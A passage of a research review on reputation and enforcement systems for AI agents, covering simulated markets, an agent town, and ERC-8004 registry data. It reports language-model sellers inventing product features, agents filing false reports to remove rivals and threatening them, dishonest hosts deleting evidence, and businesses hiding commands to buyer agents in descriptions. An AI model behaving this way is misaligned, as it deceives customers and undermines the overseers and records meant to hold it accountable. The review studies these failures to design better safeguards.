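Reputation made a large difference, but gossip, the part of RepuNet that resembles pooling, added only two to four percentage points. With 20 agents, most could probably learn enough about their partners from their own dealings. Gossip would also have been a poor source of warnings, since about 90% of it in the energy-saving game was positive. The starting conditions also helped, because Ren and colleagues gave some agents a preference for the common good and others for their own gain, so cooperative agents had like-minded partners to find.

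*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test for its gossip system, ALIGN. Every agent is self-interested, and in the main game no two agents meet more than once, so none can repay a favour directly. In each round, one member of a pair can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. The donor becomes the recipient in the next round, with a different partner.

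If agents help only those with a clean record, helping costs c now and brings b one round later. With a discount factor γ, which is the value of a unit of income next round relative to one today, helping pays if

γ × b ≥ c

This works only if the game has no known last round. Otherwise cooperation unravels from the end, as in the chain-store example.

Without gossip, six of the eight models tested never helped anyone in the open-ended game. GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. When recipients could gossip by posting public messages about how donors had treated them, the rates rose to between 60% and 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode always helped, and o4-mini helped 98% of the time. Qwen3-235B averaged 69%, with a standard error of 24 points across five runs, so gossip was much less dependable for some models than for others.

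The reasoning models followed the incentives fairly closely. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with gossip, and they generally helped less when future income counted for less. Some chat models helped even when they had nothing to gain. If this carries over to real markets, a registry would have the least influence over an agent that follows incentives closely and expects its operator to retire it soon.

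Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had not agreed on what the digits meant, and several models still did worse even when they had agreed. This is some evidence for giving readers the record as well as the score.

Gossip also remained useful when some agents lied. In one test, two agents cheated everyone, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars by checking the gossip against their own experience. A supplier can't make this check if it has never dealt with an agent or with those reporting on it.

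### When a lower score changes behaviour

Writing a product listing gives an agent many more ways to cheat than simply choosing whether to help. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 30 language-model sellers in a simulated market wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Ratings had little effect on the sellers' behaviour. Even when they were told to be honest, between 63% and 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

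The simulated marketplace could not check the listings and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It reduced a seller's reputation, which ran from 0 to 1, by

penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ)

or by nothing if the complaint rate was below τ. The constant c sets the overall severity. Yang and colleagues set τ at about 7.5% and λ at about 3.6. An honest seller with mistaken complaints on 5% of sales therefore lost nothing. A seller with complaints on 10.5% exceeded the allowance by three points, and with a perfect reputation it lost 4.6 times as much as it would have with a reputation of zero. The reason for this difference is an assumption that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so that each complaint against one of them stands for more lies.

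Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under the Beta rule. But the allowance also lets a seller lie a little without being penalized. In the worst case Yang and colleagues calculated, such a seller misled about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common.

The penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. It protected buyers mainly by sending fewer of them to dishonest sellers, so the record helped detect dishonesty but did not deter it.

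Sellers became more honest when software added a note to their instructions after their reputation fell. The note told them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider anything that might have reduced them, but didn't mention honesty. When the note stayed in memory, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points in two open models that had lied heavily, and by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A general note added at the same times had no effect. If the specific note was removed once the seller's reputation recovered, the lying returned.

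Explaining the link between lying, reputation and sales to the sellers in every round was much less effective. They talked about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false. A registry might still deter misconduct by agents that ignore their scores, because an operator that wanted its sales back could add the more effective note.

An agent whose instructions call for conflict is harder to deter. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten Grok agents that could work, vote, make friends, punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Agents could report crimes, and the offender received a penalty if the report was proven. The profile of one agent, Anchor, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". In the study where agents could file reports from anywhere, Anchor received 54 of the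 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

This doesn't show that language models are impossible to deter, because even an agent that calculated perfectly would have kept committing crimes. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report lost it 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report were proven, the expected loss was about 69 points, less than the gain.

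The other nine agents showed weak signs of deterrence. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses, and 11 when a signed record of every action could prove any reported crime. But in the second case the agents were also told in their instructions that a reported crime was always proven, which may have caused the drop. In an earlier study, signing every action without enforcing any rules had no meaningful effect on crime.

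Hyland-Wood and colleagues found prevention far more effective than penalties. When the software blocked the four criminal actions, no crime occurred, as the design guaranteed. They also cite *CoopEval*, which compared four ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents and found that contracts and mediators did much better than reputation. A reputation record is more useful for conduct that no rule can block in advance, such as misleading a customer in an otherwise permitted message.

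### False reports against rivals

A formula generated the complaints in Yang and colleagues' market, so none were malicious. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt let the agents write their own reports. They simulated marketers competing for attention on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing businesses sharing a lake. Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran every condition with eight random seeds.

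The researchers created one kind of bad agent by giving a model extra training on bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned marketing, fishing or reporting. The matching good agents had extra training on good advice and secure code. All the agents received the same rules, but those trained on bad advice and insecure code broke them much more often, for instance by inventing product claims and customer endorsements.

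Any agent could report another, and under the simplest enforcement rule a single report removed its target for the rest of the simulation. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In some of their written reasoning, the bad agents explicitly discussed using reports to eliminate competitors. A few tried to recruit others to file reports, or threatened their rivals.

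In the fishing setting, the same kind of bad agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt think this was strategic. A boat that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent gains from reporting it accurately. But a marketer gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, so a registry should be warier of a seller's complaint about another seller than of a complaint that has just lost a supplier a good customer.

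Other bad agents got their aims from instructions, which ranged from a general command to win at all costs to an explicit suggestion to misuse reports. In the fishing setting, even the agents given only the general command filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Keeping a record of the reporters

Checking reports before acting on them helped in all twelve conditions, which combined three settings with four kinds of bad agent. A small language model examined the accused agent's recent actions and removed the agent only if it found a clear violation. But this model had to examine every report, and false reporters faced no penalty for trying again.

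One remedy, called Backfire, removes anyone whose report fails the check. Another, RepVote, gives each reporter a reliability score, using the Beta formula with a more favourable starting point:

reliability = (valid reports + 2) / (valid reports + false reports + 3)

A new reporter starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds its author's reliability to a running total against the accused agent, and the checking model examines the case only when this total reaches 2/3. One report from a new reporter is enough to trigger a check, but a report from a less reliable reporter needs support from other reports.

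RepVote is lenient towards an agent that mixes true and false reports. Ye and Steinhardt therefore considered counting each false report three times, and then a rule called EscRepVote, under which the penalty also grows with each false report. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and the fourth as 12, which adds up to 30. For a reporter with four valid reports and four false ones, the rules give:

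| Rule | Reliability | Reports at this level needed for a check |
|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 6/11 = 0.55 | 2 |
| Triple penalty | 6/19 = 0.32 | 3 |
| EscRepVote | 6/37 = 0.16 | 5 |

Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each rule removed bad agents while sparing good ones, on a scale where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. With the badly trained agents, the simplest rule scored 1.33 in the marketing setting and 1.10 in the chatbot setting, while EscRepVote scored 2.76 and 2.39. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 conditions, often with less checking than having the model examine every report.

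No rule performed best in every setting. Backfire scored 6.83 against chatbots explicitly told to misuse reports, because every false report put the agent that filed it at risk of removal. But it scored 0.72 against the badly trained chatbots, worse than chance, partly because it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake. A score provider that doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect would be safer with EscRepVote.

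Under EscRepVote, an honest reporter's reliability score falls as its occasional mistakes accumulate, a weakness that might not show within 15 rounds. Suppose an honest reporter is wrong one time in ten. After 100 reports, ten of them false, its reliability is 92/258, or 0.36. After 1,000 reports it is about 0.06, although the reporter's error rate hasn't changed. RepVote would give it about 0.9 at both points. A permanent registry using EscRepVote would need to let old mistakes expire, or reports from its most active honest reporters would gradually lose almost all their weight.

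Removals would also be less reliable in most markets than they appear here, because a smaller share of agents are bad. If a rule removes 60% of bad agents and 20% of good ones, 75% of the agents it removes are bad when half of all agents are bad, but only about 3% are when 1% of all agents are bad.

### Retaliation and dishonest record-keepers

Reporting honestly can expose the reporter to retaliation. In the simulated town, offenders went on to commit crimes against the agents that had reported them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues counted 28 and 33 such crimes in the two enforcement conditions of one study, and 15 and 17 in the two enforcement conditions of the next. A score provider could hide who filed each complaint, much as the freelance marketplace did by publishing private ratings in batches, but this would be harder when the agent complained about has only three customers.

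Whoever keeps the record can do more damage than a vengeful agent. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform. In some runs, the host's software let that organisation's agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents.

When the dishonest host kept the only record, its agents committed 71 crimes over five runs. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints against them but all 55 of its own false reports. In another five runs, each organisation checked every signed action for itself, and an action took effect only if every organisation except its author's accepted it. The same attempts at cheating produced no crimes, and none of the 55 false reports succeeded. An honest central host had prevented crime just as well, so the shared record's advantage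 was that the organisations did not have to trust a host.

The agents did little to protect themselves. Those in the two honest organisations suffered 11 crimes on the first day and filed 3 complaints. On the second day they suffered 21 and filed 24, although the host had not upheld any complaints. Nobody proposed expelling an agent from the cheating organisation, even though the rules allowed it. If real agents are as passive, their operators will have to notice when a score provider is dishonest. But the agents in the experiment may have been less suspicious because their instructions said that the record would prove any reported crime.

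Letting every organisation check every action creates a different risk. A dishonest organisation could halt its rivals' work by refusing to accept their legitimate actions. The study didn't test this, because the cheating organisation in its simulation always treated the others' actions fairly.

Hyland-Wood and Ewin designed the shared-record protocol, and all three researchers designed the rules that run on it, so they had an interest in the result. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published the code and data. All the agents used the same Grok model, and the runs lasted two or three simulated days, which is very little time for agents to stop relying on an institution.

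### Agents as buyers

Reputation matters only if buyers pay attention to it, and a purchasing agent may base its choices on the wrong things. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents order from businesses' agents. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents did not compare large numbers of suppliers by score unprompted, although a purchasing agent could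 in principle rank a thousand of them this way.

Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses fake credentials, such as a Michelin listing, or invented reviews and customer numbers. Other businesses made alarming claims about competitors or hid commands to the customer's agent in their own descriptions. The models were vulnerable to manipulation, though not all in the same way. Customers had no way to leave ratings in this market, so a restaurant with an invented award lost nothing when its customers found out.

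In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect of such claims in money. They showed models two similar products with the same star rating, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows how large a price premium each sentence could offset for headphones.

| Claim | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
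|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

For comparison, 2,000 good ratings were worth about 8% to the postcard dealer on eBay. The settings are too different to compare precisely, but an unsupported sentence can clearly have an effect comparable to that of a real record. Claude Sonnet's figures were low partly because it is sensitive to price. When prices were equal, it too usually preferred the product with the expert recommendation.

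Some claims influenced the models more than others. GPT-4o gave almost no weight to a recommendation by audio experts when the product was a coffee machine. But a claim's relevance is no evidence that it is true, since a dishonest seller can easily invent a relevant expert. A purchasing agent would be safer if its software took credentials and ratings only from a registry and ignored those in the seller's text.

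*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that shopping agents favoured products with better ratings and more reviews. The size of the effect varied widely between models and changed when a provider upgraded its model. The penalty for a lower score will therefore depend on which models a seller's customers use, and a seller could lose half its orders after an upgrade even if its record had not changed.

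### Separate platforms and new names

Searches found no experiment that pools language-model agents' records across separate platforms or lets the agents escape a record by changing identity. Yang and colleagues list cross-platform reputation as future work. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that existing research has not fully addressed what happens to an agent's reputation when it moves between domains.

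In the experiments on enforcement, each agent kept one name and one model within a single environment. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations ended after 15 rounds, and Yang and colleagues' sellers had only five or six rounds. None of these studies compared a pooled record with what separate sites could have found on their own. They also dealt mostly with frequent misconduct, which is easier to catch than one large fraud by an agent that has behaved well for 5,000 jobs.

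Preventing agents from changing names may matter most under the stricter rules. After four valid and four false reports, an agent that could start again under a new name would raise its reliability from 0.55 to 0.67 under RepVote, but from 0.16 to 0.67 under EscRepVote. EscRepVote, which performed most consistently in the simulations, therefore also gives a dishonest reporter the strongest reason to change its name. Removal wouldn't be permanent either if the agent could rejoin under a new name in the next round.

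A direct test could put purchasing agents in fifty simulated shops and have some of the agents make three false refund claims in each. The shops would share a reputation record in half the runs. Operators could pay to change an agent's name or swap its model midway, and the researchers would vary the price. The test would show how many more bad agents the shops catch with a shared record, and how expensive a new name has to be before operators stop using one to escape a bad record.

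The closest study so far, *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), pools records of real payments instead of reports on conduct. It covers 66 million agent transactions on 16 blockchains over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each on average. It rates service providers by tracing payments outward from parties the buyer already trusts, using maximum flow and two looser variants.

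They then simulated attackers trying to manipulate the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulation cost the attackers 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. This suggests that a pooled record can resist fake customers at a useful scale. But the attackers were simulated, and a payment shows only that someone bought the service. Customers who haven't noticed a flaw in a provider's code will keep paying, and the provider's rating will stay high.

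## Measurements of agent registries in use

ERC-8004, a proposed standard whose contracts have run on Ethereum since January 2026, lets anyone register an AI agent and lets others publish ratings of it. Because the entries are on public blockchains, researchers can see which account posted each rating and where that account got its first money, which is more than most private marketplaces let outsiders check.

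### What the registries store

ERC-8004 has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. Registering an agent creates a token that its owner can sell or give away. The token can link to a registration file, which lists the web addresses of the agent's services and describes the agent, but nobody checks the description. The designers acknowledge in an earlier draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, that they cannot guarantee that an agent works as advertised or is harmless.

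Antoine (2026), in *ERC-8004*, notes that ratings stay with an agent's token when it changes owners, so someone can buy an agent with a good record and put any model behind it. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, counted 1,961 transfers in about two weeks among the first 10,000 agents, although platforms that register agents for customers may account for many of these.

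Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) lists the contents of a feedback entry. Each entry identifies the agent and the reviewer's account, and gives a value, the number of decimal places in that value, and up to two tags for what it measures. A value of 9,700 with two decimal places and the tag "successRate" means 97%. The reviewer can also name the service it used and link to a file of evidence, with a hash for detecting later changes to the file. Reviewers can revoke their entries, but the revocation is public too. Anyone can attach a response, such as an operator's proof of a refund.

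The registry rejects ratings from an agent's registered owner or operator but accepts them from every other account, without requiring proof that the reviewer has dealt with the agent. The earlier draft required reviewers to have the agent's signed permission. That would have kept out strangers, but an agent could also have withheld permission from customers it meant to cheat.

The validation registry is for independent validators, who check an agent's work and grade it from 0 to 100. They might rerun the job or rely on secure hardware. The standard leaves others to pay validators, punish dishonest ones, calculate reputation scores and resist Sybil attacks.

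### The state of the registries in May 2026

The most thorough measurement is *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), by Xiong, Li and colleagues. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and 155,300 feedback records. They found no validation registry operating on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
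|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no payment or task evidence | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged records go | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

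About 12,000 of the 173,000 agents (7%) had a valid registration file that declared a service. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a link, but tens of thousands shared the same description of a trading agent.

The number that work is probably lower still, because an operator can declare a service that doesn't run. On 2 December, the data firm behind ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated* contacted 2,520 servers that host agents, and 369 responded successfully.

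Agents could collect ratings without offering any service. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a customer who found them in the registry could not tell what they did or how to reach them.

Hardly any of the ratings cited a payment or a completed task. Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had paid without mentioning it. They looked for any transfer of USDC, a digital dollar, made by the method that agents' payments on the x402 protocol use. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made one. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service, but a supplier could not tell that from their ratings.

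### Who wrote the ratings

Every new account on these blockchains needs the chain's own currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent each reviewer this currency. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also joined groups on different blockchains when the same account had funded reviewers on both. The flagged reviewers in the table are those that shared an original funder with other reviewers.

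Shared funding doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. The rule excludes smart contracts as funders, but exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts. Two strangers who withdraw from the same exchange could therefore be grouped together. Tracing the money back through several accounts makes such accidental links more likely. Customers would also look coordinated if a platform paid their first fees.

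The few ratings with payment evidence suggest that this is a real concern. On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment, and the rule flagged 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues traced 669 of the 770 to actual payments, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cited a real payment. All but one of the 669 payments went through the same job platform. Some of these reviewers may have been real customers whose first money came from a common source. Others may have been operators paying their own agents, or may have cited someone else's payment.

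The rule can also miss coordinated reviewers. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts through a smart contract, and the rule ignores funding of that kind. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

On BNB Smart Chain, the exact method matters less because the ratings were so concentrated. One group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 ratings, and nearly three-quarters of those gave a score of 70. Even if these were 20 separate people, which seems unlikely, a supplier could learn little about customers' general experience from a record that depends so heavily on them.

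Across the three blockchains, removing the flagged ratings leaves 82% of rated agents with no ratings. Among agents with other feedback, the flagged ratings typically raised the score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. On Ethereum, 81% of the rated agents that customers could hire, meaning those with a valid file and a declared service, had flagged ratings, compared with 26% of all rated agents.

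### Scores on more than one blockchain

Xiong and colleagues found no clear correlation between agents' ratings on different blockchains, though one would be expected if ratings measured something stable about an agent. The correlation was 0.05 among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 among 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base. Neither is distinguishable from zero, although a sample of 28 could hide a moderate relationship.

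The larger comparison is also limited because nearly all 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to compare with their scores on Base. A supplier could not have used such similar scores to choose between agents either.

Antoine presents the standard as a way for any blockchain to read a reputation earned on another. This is technically possible, but Xiong and colleagues advise against combining the scores yet. Someone would first have to prove that the registrations on different blockchains belong to the same agent, and each record would have to be reliable on its own. Otherwise an operator could manufacture ratings wherever they are cheapest and use them everywhere.

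### The price of a better average

The reputation registry can return the average of a chosen set of ratings. If ratings run from 0 to 100, an agent's owner can raise its average to a target by adding ratings of 100:

ratings needed = existing ratings × (target − current average) / (100 − target)

An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median cost of posting a rating was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. At those prices, the ten ratings would cost about 3 cents on Base and 55 cents on Ethereum.

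The attack is cheaper than this for most agents because they have so few ratings. Among ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one extra rating of 100 to reach a score of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

The deployed registry doesn't limit values to 100, so a competitor could ruin an agent's average with a single entry. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

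Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute any payment, median earnings were $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating. Many payments could not be attributed to a particular agent, so these agents may have earned more. The sums are tiny, but the registry doesn't limit what a buyer might entrust to a highly rated agent. *AgentValve* caps that exposure.

Even honest ratings can produce a meaningless average. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers appear to score out of 5 and others out of 100, so one perfect score of each kind would average 52.5. On Base, some entries record revenue, with values typically around 1,600, while another 2,946 record trades, all with a value of zero. The standard permits this because it lets developers decide what to measure.

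### The case for a registry without scores

ERC-8004's summary function requires users to choose whose ratings to count, and the documentation warns that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks. The designers never offered the plain average as a trust signal and expected other services to assess reviewers and calculate scores. Antoine considers this a strength because competing services can interpret the same entries and no single company controls an agent's reputation.

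Xiong and colleagues accept that this was the intention, and they discussed their findings with the standard's proposers before revising the paper. But the services meant to assess reviewers did not yet exist. Without them, a supplier would have to know which reviewers to trust before looking up an agent, and would then need the registry less. Better services could correct how scores are calculated, but they could not recover evidence that reviewers never supplied.

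Xiong and colleagues propose several repairs, which they have not built or tested:

- The registry would apply a standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it from searches.
- Each tag would have a fixed unit and range, so that nobody averages dollars with percentages.
- The default summary would use a median or leave out extreme values, and would limit each reviewer's influence. (One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.)
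- Every rating would cite a payment or task that others can verify, or at least carry a label if it doesn't.
- Influence would become more expensive as the value at stake rises, for instance through a deposit that a reviewer forfeits after a successful dispute.
- Reviewers with the same funder would have a joint limit on their influence, and the ban on rating one's own agent would cover accounts that share the owner's funding.

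Using the median would keep the single rating of −155,000 from distorting an agent's score, but many fake ratings together could still change it. If an agent had ten honest ratings of 80, nine fake ratings of 100 would leave the median at 80, but a tenth would raise it to 90 and an eleventh to 100. On Base, all eleven fake ratings would cost only about 3 cents in total.

Payment evidence would help more if the registry checked it, although operators could still pay their own agents. A limit on each group of accounts would make this harder, but if accounts were grouped by shared funders, thousands of an exchange's customers could count as one reviewer. Operators could also avoid the limit by funding each account from a different source. The two changes are likely to work better together, since each extra account would then need both its own source of money and a payment that the registry has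 checked.

### Later counts and revisions

The registries have grown since May, but it is hard to say by how much. In October, ASPERN's *independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital* reported 941,317 registrations. In December, the firm counted 2,361,344 under a slightly different label, so part of the increase may reflect wider coverage. Both totals include more blockchains than the three Xiong and colleagues studied.

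ASPERN's all-time total of payments between agents fell from $1.0 million in October to $170,215 in December. An all-time total can't fall unless someone corrects it or changes what it includes, which is another reason to treat ASPERN's counts with caution.

Ten accounts had written 34% of the 912,753 ratings in the December data. Of the 236,855 agents with any rating, 217,906 had only one reviewer. The other 18,949, or 0.8% of all registrations, had two or more, so they were the only agents for which ratings from different reviewers could be pooled.

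One account wrote 65.8% of the feedback in Liu's data on the first 10,000 Ethereum agents. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) also reports that ownership and feedback are highly concentrated. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that registered agents rarely rate one another. Most feedback comes from ordinary accounts, which may belong to people or software.

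Antoine describes plans for a second version of ERC-8004 with a standard format for payment proofs in feedback. A draft extension, ERC-8294, would let a customer request a check by several validators and specify how many separate operators must run them, according to the Taiwanese news report *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026). This is a sensible precaution because ten validators with the same owner are no safer than one, but someone would still have to establish that the operators are separate.

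### Commercial schemes

Signed requests, Know Your Agent checks and the certificates of Agent Name Service verify identity or permission but don't rate conduct.

ERC-8126, another proposal published by Ethereum, would give agents a risk score from 0 to 100. The score would come from checks of an agent's code, website and wallet, so it could reveal a security flaw but not a history of cheating customers. Only the agent's owner could see the detailed results, which would make them less useful to a supplier who is suspicious of the agent.

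ASPERN comes closer to a credit bureau for agents. It offers reports on who pays an agent, whether the agent finishes its work, who is behind it and whether sanctions apply. The reports cover some actual conduct, but only what blockchains and trading venues make public. If the purchasing agent paid its fifty suppliers by card, its false claims would not appear in those public records.

Xiong and colleagues give Helixa as an example of an outside scoring service. It calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base instead of relying on the registry's average. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a research platform that agents consult before they use a service. Afterwards, they submit ratings with evidence. Cairn combines the ratings with a version of the Beta rule in which old reports count for less over time, and Chard tested it against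 simulated liars and colluding groups.

Independent checks of every job would produce better evidence than ratings, but Ramji and colleagues point out that the checks can cost far more than the work. Some evaluators charge at least $1, whereas the median payment in the researchers' data was one cent. Their own system, Anduin, therefore uses only past payments. They developed it at Circle, the company that issues USDC.

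Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $10, and another customer has paid the same weather service $6 and a mapping service $8. Anduin gives the mapping service a score of 6 through this connection, the smallest of the three amounts. A fraudster who owns the mapping service and controls the other customer's account can replace the $8 with any sum, because the money returns to them. To raise the score, the fraudster has to spend more at the weather service, and they don't get that money back.

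Searches found no commercial scheme that publishes how many honest agents it wrongly flags or how many bad ones it misses. The nearest equivalent is a test of Anduin, in which Ramji and colleagues hid later payments from the system and used it to predict which new provider each buyer would pay next. The best version ranked the right provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers.

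Payments therefore help predict what buyers will choose, but they don't show whether those choices were good. A buyer who has not yet made any payments gets no ratings. Anduin rates only sellers, so the purchasing agent would have no score even if it had cheated many suppliers.

### Sharing incidents instead of scores

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a different kind of shared record. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the alliance's draft rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE.

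Companies that joined SAFE would have to report cases in which an AI system gained unauthorised access to someone else's system or exposed confidential information. They would also have to report some near misses, and cases in which an agent kept probing a live system after its operator suspected it had no permission. The operator would have to report even if the agent had mistaken its environment for a simulation.

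Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90. They would also preserve the agent's instructions, actions, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it records everything the agent does. He says the alliance modelled SAFE on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety.

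SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend safeguards. It would not give agents scores, so a supplier could not use it to decide whether to accept an order. But its investigations could supply the confirmed cases of misconduct that a new registry would lack. If SAFE recorded the model and configuration involved in each case, a registry could also check whether other agents with the same setup had received complaints.

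The purchasing agent's false refund claims would probably fall outside SAFE's rules, because the agent doesn't break into or leak anything. SAFE would also depend mainly on companies reporting their own failures, and they would have no legal protection under the draft if they did. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, says there has been little resistance, and the security industry routinely shares information about threats. That willingness might not last if score providers lowered a company's score for every report, since a company that admitted an incident would score lower than one that hid it. Score providers could avoid this by penalising an incident much more heavily when someone other than the company reveals it.

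## Who controls the scores: concentration, errors and appeal

A company that held most of the reports on AI agents could largely determine which agents get hired. Credit bureaus, credit-rating agencies and blocklist operators have similar power over borrowers, bond issuers and senders of email, and disputes over that power have produced several decades of law.

### Why a few providers tend to win

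Suppose three suppliers, chosen at random, have complained about an agent. A score provider that receives reports from 60% of all suppliers has a 94% chance of holding at least one of the complaints (1 − 0.4³). A rival with the other 40% has a 78% chance. If both charge the same fee, a new supplier will prefer the larger provider and probably send its own reports there too. Once the larger provider reaches 80% of suppliers, its chance rises to 99% and the rival's falls to 49%.

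A provider's size matters even more for rare misconduct. In the earlier example, a provider with 200 sites caught more bad agents than one with 50, and a much larger share of its flags were correct. Four separate providers with 50 sites each would therefore do much worse than one provider with all 200.

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion dominate US consumer credit reporting, and each has files on more than 200 million people. All three survive partly because a lender can send the same data to each at little extra cost. A common format for reports on agents, and a ban on exclusive reporting deals, could help smaller score providers in the same way.

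In April, Experian (2026) announced Agent Trust, which links an agent to a verified person. The Paypers reports that Agent Trust includes a registry of trust scores based on agents' behaviour over time. Visa lets merchants check an agent's authority, and Cloudflare enforces the checks before traffic reaches a website. Akamai, which also delivers web traffic for other companies, joined them in May, according to FinTech Global's *Experian adds Akamai to AI agent trust ecosystem* (2026).

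### Who pays, and what else the provider sells

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the issuer is to repay. Three of them, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, account for about 95% of ratings in the United States. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s issuers have mostly paid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that packaged mortgages into securities could therefore hire whichever agency promised the best grade. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the conflict of interest doesn't explain the whole failure.

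Scoring companies would have the same conflict of interest if operators paid for their own agents' scores. Credit bureaus mostly charge lenders, which gives the bureaus a reason to identify bad borrowers. But the person harmed by a false entry isn't the bureau's main customer.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes rating agencies for AI agents and a separate body to audit them. The auditor would check every change to a score and look for inflated ratings like those that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Another audit would check that the same record earns the same score in Singapore, London and Frankfurt. These audits would make favouritism harder, but they would not catch a false report that the agency had processed correctly.

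A provider that also sells agents has a reason to give its rivals' agents lower scores. In a similar case, the security company Malwarebytes labelled a competitor's programs as potentially unwanted and blocked them. The competitor sued, alleging that Malwarebytes had done so for anticompetitive reasons. US law generally protects companies that filter objectionable material, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that this protection does not cover blocking a competitor for such reasons.

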